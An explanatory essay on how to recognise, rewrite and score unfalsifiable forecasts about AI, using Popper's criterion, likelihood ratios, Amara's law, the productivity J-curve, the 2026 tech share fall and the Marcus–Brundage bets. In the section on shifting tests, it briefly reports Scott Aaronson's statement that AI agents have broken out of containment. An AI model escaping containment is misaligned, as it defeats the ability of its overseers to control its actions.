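# Unfalsifiable forecasts about AI: how to recognise, rewrite and score them

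## What makes a forecast checkable

A forecast is a statement about the future that later events can support or undermine. Governments, companies and investors act on forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), and they disagree widely about what to expect. Part of this disagreement is hard to settle because many statements about the future of AI fit whatever happens. For example, someone who believes that "AI will change everything" can read a good year for AI as confirmation and a bad year as a delay before the change, so no year will ever force them to withdraw the claim. A claim is unfalsifiable when its holder would accept no observation as evidence against it.

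Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, made a more checkable forecast in November 2026, in a podcast debate with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group that published the scenario *AI 2027*. The host, Dwarkesh Patel (2026), reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives around a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AIs speed up AI research, and the better AIs that result speed it up further. Patel also gave 2040 as Erdil's median date for "full automation", meaning that Erdil thinks it about as likely to come before 2040 as after. Erdil may turn out to be badly wrong, but in January 2029 people can compare his 20% with what happened, whereas "AI will change everything" gives no date for such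 a check.

### The parts of a forecast

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. This definition covers what a forecast can be about. To check a forecast, a reader also has to know what event it predicts, how large the event must be, when it must happen by, where to look up the answer, and how probable the forecaster thinks it is.

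If a forecast doesn't name a clear event, two people can agree on every fact about the year 2030 and still disagree about whether it came true. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasters, lists "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do whatever a person can) as a term with too many meanings to use unexplained. Erdil's "full automation" is also ambiguous. It might mean automating every job, every task, or only work done at a computer, and these could happen decades apart.

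A checkable forecast states how large the effect will be, because almost any technology has some effect. "AI will transform medicine" comes true on a generous reading once hospitals use AI to schedule appointments. In the debate, Erdil gave the rough size of the explosion as ten years of progress in six months "or whatever, something like this". That is fine in conversation, but he would have to commit to a figure before anyone could score the forecast.

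Without a deadline, a forecast that something will happen can never fail, and even a slightly loose deadline causes trouble. Patel wrote "before 2029", while Erdil spoke of "the next three years", which run to late November 2029. An explosion in the summer of 2029 would count on Erdil's wording but not on Patel's. Dates also expose a change of mind. In April 2025, Erdil and his colleague Tamay Besiroglu appeared on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and the description of the episode, *AGI is Still 30 Years Away* (2025), gave the pair "2045+ timelines". The median of 2040 is clearly earlier, by at least five years, though the exact gap is hard to tell because "2045+" has no upper end and "AGI" and "full automation" need not be the same event.

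People most often forget to name the source that will settle the question. Metaculus, a website where volunteers post and forecast questions, tells question writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to name a reliable published source and to plan for the case where it stops publishing. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write 1,499 forecasting questions and had an expert check the answers to 100 of them. The expert judged that three had no valid answer. A US government shutdown had halted data collection for one, and the permitted sources did not publish the figures for the other two. Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the human-written questions on Metaculus have been annulled, which leaves them without an answer.

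A forecast can name an event and a deadline and still be hard to score because it leaves out the probability. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, predicted AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, "but plausibly as early as next year". If the deadline passes without such AIs, readers won't know whether Patel was 95% sure and badly wrong or 60% sure and a little unlucky.

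| Part | "AI will change everything" | Erdil on an intelligence explosion | Erdil on full automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | None | AIs speed up AI research in a feedback loop | "Full automation", with no definition |
| Size | "Everything" | AIs more competent than any human expert | "Full" |
| Deadline | None | Before 2029 | 2040 |
| Source | None | None | None |
| Probability | None | About 20% | 50%, from the meaning of "median" |

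Erdil's statements are far from perfect, because they name no source and the two sides could argue for years over whether a borderline case counted as an explosion. Forecasters guard against such disputes with resolution criteria, which are written rules specifying what event, by what date and according to what source, would make a forecast true or false. Metaculus asks question writers to define their terms even at the risk of pedantry, work through edge cases beforehand, and state the time zone. It also recommends a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could answer it definitively. Metaculus gives "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" as an example of a question that struggles to pass. Even a clairvoyant who saw everything the AI did would still have to ask what counts as a goal and who supplied it.

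Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for less than $100. Near the end of 2021 it was unclear who had won, because the terms did not define "regularly sell" or "restaurant", and an arbiter had to decide. Strict criteria can also produce the wrong answer. One forecasting question asked whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date, and its rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. North Korea launched the missile, but the official answer was no because the Department never confirmed it.

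Checkability matters even if forecasts are judged by the decisions they lead to. The National Research Council argues that a forecast succeeds if it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, and that accuracy is desirable but not strictly required. A vague warning can meet this standard by prompting sensible preparation. But the Council also concedes that only hindsight shows whether a decision was good, and that is hard to judge in hindsight when nobody can establish what the forecaster predicted.

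### Popper's criterion

The standard account of what makes a claim testable comes from the philosopher Karl Popper. In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Popper (1957) recalled being bothered in Vienna in 1919 that admirers of the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler saw confirmations everywhere. He once told Adler about a child whose case did not seem to fit Adler's theory at all. Adler, who had never seen the child, immediately explained the case by feelings of inferiority. Popper later imagined one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it and another who dies trying to save a child. According to Adler's theory, the first man needed to prove to himself that he dared to commit a crime, and the second that he dared to attempt a rescue. Freud's theory could also explain both men, and Popper could not think of any behaviour that would have contradicted either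 theory.

Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars whose light passes close to the sun should appear slightly shifted away from it. Arthur Eddington's expedition tested this by photographing such stars during the eclipse of 1919. Karl Popper thought that finding no shift would have refuted the theory. He concluded that every good theory forbids certain outcomes, and that the more it forbids, the better it is. In his view, a confirmation counts only if the prediction was risky, meaning that someone without the theory would have expected something else. He thought astrologers had escaped refutation by a soothsayer's trick: "to predict things so vaguely that the predictions can hardly fail".

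By this standard, "AI will change everything" is hard to check because it doesn't clearly rule out any outcome. If productivity stayed flat for ten years, someone who believes it could still say that the change is late.

The criterion is hard to apply to real people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* collects the main objections. Imre Lakatos argued that if astronomers had pointed a telescope where Newton's theory placed Neptune and found nothing, they would have blamed the atmosphere or an unseen asteroid belt and kept the theory. Scientists always test a theory together with other assumptions, and when a prediction fails they can give up one of those instead. Someone who predicted rapid growth from AI can likewise say that regulation or a chip shortage held it back, and may be right. Popper came to accept such repairs as normal science and objected only to those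 made solely to escape refutation. The practical remedy is for forecasters to list the acceptable excuses before the deadline.

Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that Freud had said phobias in people whose sexual life was normal would refute his theory of anxiety neuroses. The example of the drowning child was Popper's and did not come from Freud's case histories. Critics should therefore find out what an opponent has said would change their view of AI before calling it unfalsifiable.

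### What one outcome can show

Probabilities fit Popper's criterion badly, because no finite run of outcomes strictly refutes a probability between 0 and 1. A fair coin can land heads a hundred times in a row, although nobody should expect it to. Likewise, Erdil's 20% is not contradicted whether or not the explosion comes in 2028. But a scoring rule can still grade the forecast, and Erdil's 20% will score worse if the explosion happens than if it doesn't.

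An observation can also shift a reader's trust from one forecaster to another. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation under one claim divided by its probability under the rival claim. Multiplying the odds before the observation by this ratio gives the odds after it. Suppose a reader trusts Kokotajlo and Erdil equally, at odds of 1 to 1, and rounds Kokotajlo's "more than 50%" down to 50%.

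- If the explosion happens before 2029, Kokotajlo gave that outcome 0.5 and Erdil gave it 0.2. The ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, so the odds become 2.5 to 1 for Kokotajlo, or about 71%.
- If it does not happen, Erdil gave that outcome 0.8 and Kokotajlo gave it 0.5. The ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and the odds become 1.6 to 1 for Erdil, or about 62%.

Neither result settles the argument, and according to Patel, both men agree that their probabilities are not hugely different. The exact number still matters. Erdil said "10-20%" in the debate, and if his probability is 10%, an explosion would favour Kokotajlo by 5 to 1, twice the ratio at 20%.

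The same steps can be applied to "AI will change everything". It includes no probability for an explosion before 2029, and a holder who finds either outcome equally compatible with it has no reason to give a different probability from a sceptic's. The ratio of their probabilities is then 1 whatever happens. Each news story multiplies the odds by 1, so the holder should end the decade exactly as confident as at its start.

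Even when forecasts are well stated, it takes many questions to tell a well-calibrated 70% from a poorly calibrated 60%, because, as Bosse and colleagues point out, each question yields only a single yes or no. As a rough calculation, suppose one forecaster says 70% on every question, another says 60%, and the true rate is 70%. Each yes favours the first by 0.7/0.6, about 1.17, and each no favours the second by 0.4/0.3, about 1.33. On average the odds in favour of the first grow by about 2% per question, so it takes some 140 independent questions to reach 20 to 1. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't provide that many independent outcomes, which is why a forecaster's record on smaller questions matters so much.

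Readers usually get their starting odds from past cases. A reference class is the set of past cases with which a forecaster compares a new one, and the base rate is the share of that set in which the outcome occurred. About 30% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus have ended in yes, as did 29% of those that Bosse and colleagues generated, so someone who knows nothing else about such a question should start near 30% rather than at 50%. Much of the dispute over an intelligence explosion is about which reference class to use.

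### Untestable in principle, or only for now

"One day AI will transform the economy" can never be shown to be false, because it has no deadline. Events could still show it to be true, given an agreed meaning of "transform". Adding "by the end of 2040" makes it possible for the forecast to fail. "AI will change everything" is even harder to check. It sets no threshold for "change", so even Tetlock's clairvoyant, who can see the future, could not say whether it had come true.

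Other claims are testable but difficult to test now. Einstein's prediction concerned stars that daylight normally hides, so astronomers needed an eclipse to photograph them. Nobody can check Erdil's 2040 date for more than thirteen years. Until then, we have to rely on his nearer predictions, some of which Patel recorded. Erdil expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots to fold laundry at roughly human speed. These predictions test Erdil's judgement more than they test the 2040 date, but they can be checked within about a year. People disagree about which of the two groups the warnings of AI catastrophe belong to.

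An unfalsifiable claim can still be true. Popper accepted that much of what Freud and Adler had noticed was important. The likelihood ratio explains why being untestable doesn't make a claim less likely: if no observation favours the claim over its denial, none favours the denial over the claim, and the lack of a test cannot be evidence against both. The untestable claim that AI will one day transform the economy may well be true. But a person who is 95% sure of such a claim got that confidence from an argument or an analogy, which other people can examine directly, and not from watching events.

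## Testing what "delayed but ultimately huge" rules out

Many people expect AI to disappoint for some years and transform the economy later. When they give no date or size, they are making the delayed-but-huge claim. The speaker admits that the early years may go badly, which makes the claim sound more careful than "AI will change everything" but also means that early failure fits the forecast.

We can test such a claim by first listing the possible outcomes, then asking which of them the speaker would accept as a miss. The order matters because someone who already knows what happened can usually find a reading of the claim that fits. Asking whether AI arrives in the economy fast or slowly, and whether its effect is large or small, gives four outcomes that cover every possibility.

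| | Large effect | Small effect |
|---|---|---|
| Fast arrival | Miss: the early years did not disappoint | "Not yet": everyone uses AI, and the gains will follow |
| Slow arrival | Hit | "Not yet": firms are still learning to use AI |

Without a deadline, a forecaster can interpret "small so far" as "not yet" in 2030 and again in 2060, so neither box in the right-hand column ever counts as a miss.

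That leaves early success as the only outcome the claim rules out. If Kokotajlo is right about an intelligence explosion before 2029, and it transforms the economy within a year or two, then anyone who predicted a long disappointment was wrong. Early success would separate the believer in delayed gains from the optimist who expects them soon. It wouldn't separate the believer from the sceptic who expects the effects to stay small, because it would surprise them both. In practice, people may not hold this mistake against the believer, because the huge gains still arrived.

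### Amara's law and the hype cycle

The best-known form of the claim is Amara's law, named after Roy Amara, who headed the Institute for the Future, a forecasting think tank. It is usually worded as "We tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and ..." Futility Closet's *Amara’s Law* (2026) dates it to 1978, but the origin is uncertain. The science writer Matt Ridley, in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*, quotes Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984. Saffo expected the first instance to be in some report from the 1960s or 1970s, and recalled that Amara considered it an observation and was uncomfortable calling it his law.

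An older version was easier to check. In 1965 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider cited "a modern maxim" that people overestimate what they can do in one year and underestimate what they can do in five or ten. A reader in 1965 could have written down what people expected by 1975 and checked ten years later. The famous version has "the long run" instead, which has no definite end. It also compares effects with expectations, so it can be true of a technology with a modest long-run effect if people expected even less.

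Ridley thinks we expect too much of an innovation over the first ten years or so, too little over twenty, and get it about right at fifteen. He would "almost guarantee" many disappointed reports about self-driving cars in ten years' time, and he ventures that this pessimism will look foolish ten years after that. The column mentions AlphaGo's defeats of world champions at Go, which began in 2016, so the second date is 2036 or later. His description of the cars' eventual success, "popping up everywhere", is still vague, but readers can hold him to the date.

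They could also hold the economist Paul Krugman to his forecast. Ridley quotes his 1998 prediction that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. Krugman was badly wrong, and people could see it because he had named a year and something to compare the internet's effect with.

Other writers on the law make less specific predictions. Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law*, a column on the economics behind the saying, calls the early period "not failure, just a delay". The columnist blames the delay on frictions such as procurement rules, training and staff with settled routines. Digital music, the column's example, took about two decades to get from Napster's legal battles to a working streaming business. The columnist also thinks that nobody can forecast the long-run effects of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Both points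 may be correct, but a reader who accepts them has no early result that would count as failure and no particular late result to look for.

The research firm Gartner draws this idea as a curve called the hype cycle, which *Amara’s Law and Its Place in the Future of Tech* (Lin, 2024) credits to Jackie Fenn. Expectations climb from a "technology trigger" to a "peak of inflated expectations" and fall into a "trough of disillusionment". They then rise along a "slope of enlightenment" to a "plateau of productivity". Because the curve always includes a recovery, anyone who places a technology in the trough has already assumed that it will recover. Lin's description gives no lengths for the stages and no path for a technology that everyone abandons. People would have to count actual cases to find out how often technologies recover.

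Lin wrote in September 2024 that generative AI was probably heading for the trough, and that "rewards await those who are patient". It is hard to see how long a delay would have to be to count against this forecast. Lin counts electric vehicles as an example of Amara's law because early versions appeared in the nineteenth century and they reached 14% of car sales in 2022. The start date can also move. Lin traces AI back to Alan Turing and the Second World War, so even a breakthrough tomorrow could be counted as some eighty years late, and early success would not count against the forecast either.

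### Why slow starts are a serious argument

Ridley notes that inventors had perfected light bulbs, dynamos and electric motors by 1885, but electricity only began to transform factories in the early twentieth century. The economic historian Paul David examined the delay in a 1990 paper on the dynamo and the computer. In a steam-powered factory, a central engine turned long shafts, and belts carried power from the shafts to the machines. Owners who switched to electricity often just replaced the engine with a big motor. The larger gains came once they gave each machine its own motor, because they could then arrange the machines in the order the work required. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, citing David, write in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that reinventing the factory layout took a generation.

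Computers seemed to repeat the pattern. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote that you could "see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics", a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. Productivity, the ratio of output to the inputs that produce it, had been growing more slowly while computers spread. Total factor productivity, which counts both labour and capital as inputs, then grew by 1.63% a year in the US from 1995 to 2004, and many people thought computers were finally raising productivity. From 2005 to 2017 it grew by only 0.40% a year, so both believers and sceptics can cite this record as evidence.

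So a very large effect can start slowly, and someone who predicted electric factories in 1890 would have been right to wait. Such cases don't show how often waiting is justified, but they suggest looking for the cause of the delay, because there can be evidence of it before the gains arrive.

### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose a measurable cause. They study general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. To profit from one, a firm has to retrain staff, write software and redesign its work. These are investments, because the firm pays now and benefits later, but national accounts mostly omit them. A hypothetical firm whose 100 workers make 100 units a year illustrates the effect of this omission.

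1. The firm buys an AI system and moves 10 workers from production to reorganising the work around it. Output drops to 90 units, and measured productivity falls from 1.00 to 0.90 units per worker.
2. Those 10 workers have made something, namely a better way of working, but the accounts leave it out. If it is worth 10 units, true output is still 100 and productivity has not fallen at all.
3. The workers return to production, and the better way of working lifts output to 115 units. Measured productivity jumps to 1.15. Statisticians credit the whole gain to efficiency, although part of it is a return on the earlier investment.
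4. Once the firm's investment settles at a steady rate, the errors cancel and measured growth is accurate again.

Plotted over time, the measurement error dips and then rises, roughly like a J. For a single kind of capital, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate how far official figures understate annual productivity growth:

understatement = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (gI − gK)

Here λ/z is the market value associated with each dollar of recorded investment, and zI/Y is that investment as a share of output. The last bracket is the growth rate of investment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose each recorded dollar is associated with ten dollars of value, investment is 2% of output, and investment grows 3 percentage points faster than the capital stock. Official figures then understate growth by 9 × 0.02 × 0.03, or 0.54 percentage points a year. If investment grows more slowly than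 the capital stock, they overstate growth. Research and development has large hidden assets but almost no J-curve, because firms have invested in it steadily for decades.

The hardest part is valuing assets that nobody records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use share prices. If investors value a firm at more than its recorded assets, and the excess tends to accompany a certain kind of investment, the researchers treat the excess as hidden capital. They lacked firm-level data for software and computers, so they took a multiplier of about ten from earlier research. In the published version, *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021), correcting for the hidden capital associated with both raises the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%.

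This is a lot of hidden capital, but it does not explain the slump after 2004. In the 2018 draft, annual productivity growth fell by 1.23 percentage points on the official figures and by 1.68 on the corrected ones, because the correction adds more to the boom years than to the later ones. AI could account for little of the shortfall. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate in the draft that explaining it would have taken about $107 billion of unrecorded AI investment a year, some 2.7 to 4.1 times what companies had recently spent on AI. They found that plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years, when companies spent much less.

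The J-curve also supports "delayed" better than it supports "huge". In the model, the later overstatement offsets the earlier understatement, so errors in the level of productivity cancel in the long run. The model doesn't determine how much AI raises true productivity, and even a small real improvement could produce a J-curve.

Still, the theory gives critics something to look for, unlike Amara's law. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that if investment in a technology creates no economically significant hidden assets, the technology is not general-purpose. But they add "at that moment in time", so the technology could still qualify later. The formula suggests a stricter test. When AI investment starts growing more slowly than the stock of AI capital, measured productivity growth should begin to overstate true growth. If measured growth stays weak for years after that, without a recession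 to explain it, either the hidden assets were worth little or AI was adding little else. Erik Brynjolfsson has also accepted a test with a deadline by betting on US productivity growth in the 2020s.

### What happened in American factories

Economists can also look for the dip and recovery inside firms. McElheran, Yang and colleagues, including Brynjolfsson, did so with the US Census Bureau in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025). They had data on about 28,500 manufacturing plants in 2021, and they compared about 55,000 firms between 2012 and 2017 and then followed them to 2021. The AI was mostly for prediction, such as machine vision that spots faulty products, and it predates ChatGPT. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of plants used any AI in 2021.

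The results below are for a plant or firm whose AI use was higher by one standard deviation, a common measure of how much cases differ.

| Comparison | Years | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Plants alike in size, industry, management and technology | 2021 | 1.33% lower productivity |
| Plants whose AI use depended on having AI skills | 2021 | About 44% lower productivity |
| The same firms before and after adopting AI | 2012 to 2017 | About 2% lower performance |
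| Firms still operating in 2021 | 2017 to 2021 | 0.8% more growth in jobs, 0.5% in revenue, 0.3% in labour productivity |

The 44% estimate comes from comparing plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers did not. Plants without this barrier used slightly more AI, by 0.083 standard deviations, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If AI skills affect a plant's output only through its use of AI, dividing the output gap by the gap in AI use gives the effect of AI. But the gap in AI use is so small that dividing by it multiplies the output gap by about twelve, along with any error from that assumption. The estimate also describes only the plants whose adoption depended on these skills, about 3% of the sample, and McElheran and colleagues do not regard it as typical.

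The dip looks real, since three quite different comparisons found one. It was also more than an accounting error, because plants that adopted AI piled up unfinished goods, bought more robots and cut jobs. Older plants lost the most, and McElheran and colleagues trace about half of that loss to the plants dropping good management habits, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor workers. An unrecorded investment should pay off later, but the loss from dropping those habits may not be recovered.

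The evidence for the recovery is weaker. It covers only firms that survived, so the average leaves out those that AI helped put out of business, and McElheran and colleagues say the later gains are probably smaller than they estimate. A gain of 0.3% in labour productivity over four years also looks small next to an earlier loss of about 2%, although the two calculations differ. The data do not show when, or whether, the average firm came out ahead. This evidence gives only weak support to MIT Sloan's *The ‘productivity paradox’ of AI adoption in manufacturing firms*, which uses it to help explain why AI's economic impact has sometimes been underwhelming "despite its transformative potential".

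However, the J-curve would have failed this test in American manufacturing if early adopters had grown no faster than other firms by 2021. Economists could repeat the test on firms that adopted language models in 2023, and believers could say beforehand by which year those firms should be ahead. Without such a year, even the reasons for not adopting AI are consistent with both views. Cost held back 43% of plants and another 28% had no use for AI, but believers expect costs to fall, while sceptics expect the lack of use to last.

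### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, a share index dominated by technology companies, fell 5.5% to 24,315. That left it 11.9% below its October record (Stanciuc, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). According to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026), investors feared that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, and they doubted the returns on AI spending. Later that month the index lost 10% in a week, its steepest weekly drop since 2020.

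Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, saw this as a judgement on how companies finance AI and as useful discipline. Croucher compared it with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when many of the builders went bankrupt but demand eventually caught up with their networks. The analyst Dan Ives, whom Croucher quotes, called the selling "panic driven" and thought it was the wrong time to sell. The economist Dean Baker (2026), in *The AI Bubble*, saw a bubble deflating, with "much more to go", but allowed for a partial recovery along the way.

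Listing what shares could do next shows how little either side had to fear.

| Share prices | A believer can say | A sceptic can say |
|---|---|---|
| Recover | The selling was panic | This is the partial recovery before the next fall |
| Stay low | The industry is learning discipline | The bubble is deflating |
| Fall much further | The builders fail, as in telecoms, and the technology lives on | The bubble has burst |

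Both writers took some risk of being proved wrong. Croucher conceded that the fall would do much deeper damage if it spread from share prices to lending. Baker forecast a partial recovery, so a lasting rise above the October record would count against his forecast, although he gave no date. He also admitted that a 10.3% fall in Google's shares undermined his earlier view that the biggest cloud companies might escape without much harm.

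Croucher is right that investors can lose money on a technology that succeeds, so a believer can fairly treat the crash as weak evidence about AI's eventual effects. But a believer who relies on the J-curve can't dismiss the crash as easily, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues infer hidden capital from share prices and assume that investors price companies correctly. If high valuations in October were evidence of valuable hidden assets, then any part of November's fall that didn't come from interest rates or Nvidia's own troubles is evidence that those assets are worth less.

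Stanciuc also reported that on 5 November, the day share prices fell, new data showed stronger productivity growth over the summer than economists had expected. Neither Croucher nor Baker mentioned this data. One summer's growth proves little, but it is more direct evidence of whether AI is changing the economy than a week of share prices.

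## Testing other AI arguments that fit every outcome

Unlike the claim that AI's effects will be huge but delayed, some arguments about AI include a date or a test, yet no outcome would refute them. Listing the possible outcomes is a way to check these arguments too.

### Deadlines that keep moving

In 2015 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, said that truly self-driving cars were two years away. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus complained in a 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, that Musk had "pretty much said the same thing every year since". Each forecast could fail, and the early ones did, but anyone who hears only the latest one hears a forecast that hasn't failed yet. With a rolling deadline like this, the predicted date moves forward as time passes, so the event stays equally far away.

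People have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) checked whether forecasters do tend to pick dates about that far off. Such a date makes a researcher's work seem relevant, and most of a career will pass before anyone can prove it wrong. Armstrong and Sotala's collection had 257 predictions made since 1950, and 95 of them gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, or the year by which they thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving if they gave one.

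Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of these predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Of the expert predictions, 21 (34%) said AI would arrive in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 (39%) of the non-expert ones. The 15 predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts were no better than anyone else at predicting when AI would arrive. They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", the idea that people expect AI to arrive towards the end of their own lives, and found little support for it. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

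The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. According to *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, a post by the AI forecasting research project AI Impacts, the spreadsheet never recorded who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column about how each person reached their prediction, where one possible entry was "expert authority". Many experts who gave reasons were therefore counted as non-experts, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil and four other people appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error.

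When Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by field, the pattern was still there but less even. Overall, 36% of predictions put AI 10 to 25 years ahead. The share was 54% among AGI researchers, 47% among futurists, 27% among other AI researchers and 13% among everyone else. A window of 10 to 25 years is also wider than one of 16 to 25, so more predictions would fall in it by chance.

The failed predictions are also weaker evidence than they look. A forecast made in 2005 could only have failed by 2012 if it predicted AI in less than seven years, so failed forecasts ought to be shorter than the rest. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* argues that if they look the same, earlier forecasters were probably predicting differently. It is more useful to compare earlier and later forecasts directly. In a cleaned version of AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*,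 with 65 predictions, people writing before and after 2000 placed AI about equally far ahead, although six forecasts from before 1980 were unusually early. However, most of the 65 come from a single twenty-year period, which leaves little time for a deadline to move back.

There is some evidence that forecasters as a group preferred dates about twenty years away, but it doesn't show that any individual moved their date. The median year in Armstrong's list was 2030, which is also Patel's deadline for expert-level AI, so the joke that AI is always twenty years away may soon no longer hold.

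A forecaster can also have honest reasons for moving a date. Suppose she thinks that AI needs one more insight, which has a 3.4% chance of coming in any given year. Until it comes, her median date is always twenty years away, and she is right to make it a year later every January. Armstrong and Sotala point out that insights are much harder to date than steady work. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that nobody proved until November 2026.

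A failed forecast can also be only slightly early. *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts, includes one by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that a model in OpenAI's o-series would solve a Millennium Prize problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems, each with a $1 million prize) in 2025. The grade was "False". In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, about fluid flow. If McLau had extended the deadline by a year and dropped the model's name, the forecast would have looked like a rolling deadline but come true.

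These cases differ from Musk's in whether the forecaster says what was wrong with the old date. Someone who believes in the 3.4% can explain and defend that number. But if a forecaster was sure of two years, missed, and is just as sure of another two, they have learned nothing from the miss, and a scoring rule can penalise them for it.

### Tests that change once AI passes them

Sceptics can avoid being proved wrong by changing the test instead of the date. They can treat any failure as evidence of AI's limits and any success as evidence that the task never required real intelligence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls this a "neverending shell game". He recalls that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues would have agreed that they should be alarmed if AI agents broke out of containment or AI solved Millennium Prize problems.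 Aaronson writes that these things have now happened and that he changed his mind. He is angry with people who deny they ever doubted AI could achieve its latest feat and then name another that would *really* convince them.

To find out whether a particular sceptic does this, we have to look up what they wrote beforehand. Marcus is a good case because he wrote down his tests. In the letter to Musk he offered to bet $100,000 that in 2029 AI would not be able to do at least three of these tasks:

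- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about it
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Others joined in and raised the stake to $500,000. Marcus had therefore said exactly what would count against him.

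The 2026 results bear most directly on the last task. Aaronson reports that an OpenAI model verified the 166-page Navier–Stokes solution in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Marcus had this kind of translation in mind, although his task covers arbitrary proofs by other people. Even if AI managed this task, he would lose only if it managed two more. Forecasters on Metaculus thought this likely well before the 2026 results. Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* links to a question on whether AI would manage more than two of the five tasks before 2030, to which forecasters gave a 96% probability.

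Marcus made the terms stricter once, in June 2024, when he added that a single system must do all three tasks and that three separate systems would "obviously not count as general". The letter had always been about general intelligence, and he dated the change openly, but the new condition makes the bet harder for him to lose. This shows why people should settle such details before they bet.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (Marcus, 2026) called this "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge had guided the work for months, and it relied on Lean and a huge library of formal mathematics that has no counterpart in fields like medicine. Marcus had published similar conditions before the proof, which is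 evidence against reading his denial as the shell game. In December 2024, he and Brundage agreed on a bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* in which AI must make Nobel-calibre discoveries "with little or no human involvement". In 2022 he had written that one or two successes out of five would not show generality.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wins that bet if AI can do eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. He took a much bigger risk, putting up $20,000 against $2,000. At face value, those odds only make sense for someone at least 91% sure of winning. The Metaculus forecasters gave him a 17% chance. The tasks include writing "Pulitzer-caliber" books, so a panel of judges will have to decide what that means.

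Marcus's most famous phrase, "Deep Learning is Hitting a Wall", is harder to check. It is the title of a 2022 essay, which he told Communications of the ACM was about why scaling (training ever larger models on more data) would not lead to AGI. In a later review of his record, he conceded that the essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work", referring to an OpenAI research tool. By May 2026, he was calling the substance of the essay "100% correct" (Marcus, 2026), arguing that successful systems such as Claude Code combine language models with symbolic tools (conventional programs that follow explicit rules).

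On this reading, Marcus can attribute any AI failure to the wall and any success to symbolic tools that got round it. Nearly every useful AI product contains some conventional code, so almost no success could count against the essay. The essay does rule out a pure language model reaching AGI, but Marcus would have to specify which tools a model may use and still count as pure before this could be a real test.

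Arguments that AI will keep advancing can also fit every outcome. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes Kurzweil's argument that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but a new one always takes over and keeps overall progress accelerating. Any slowdown can then be explained as one technology levelling off before the next one arrives. Kurzweil also makes predictions that can fail. For example, he expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires it to be mistaken for a person in conversation.

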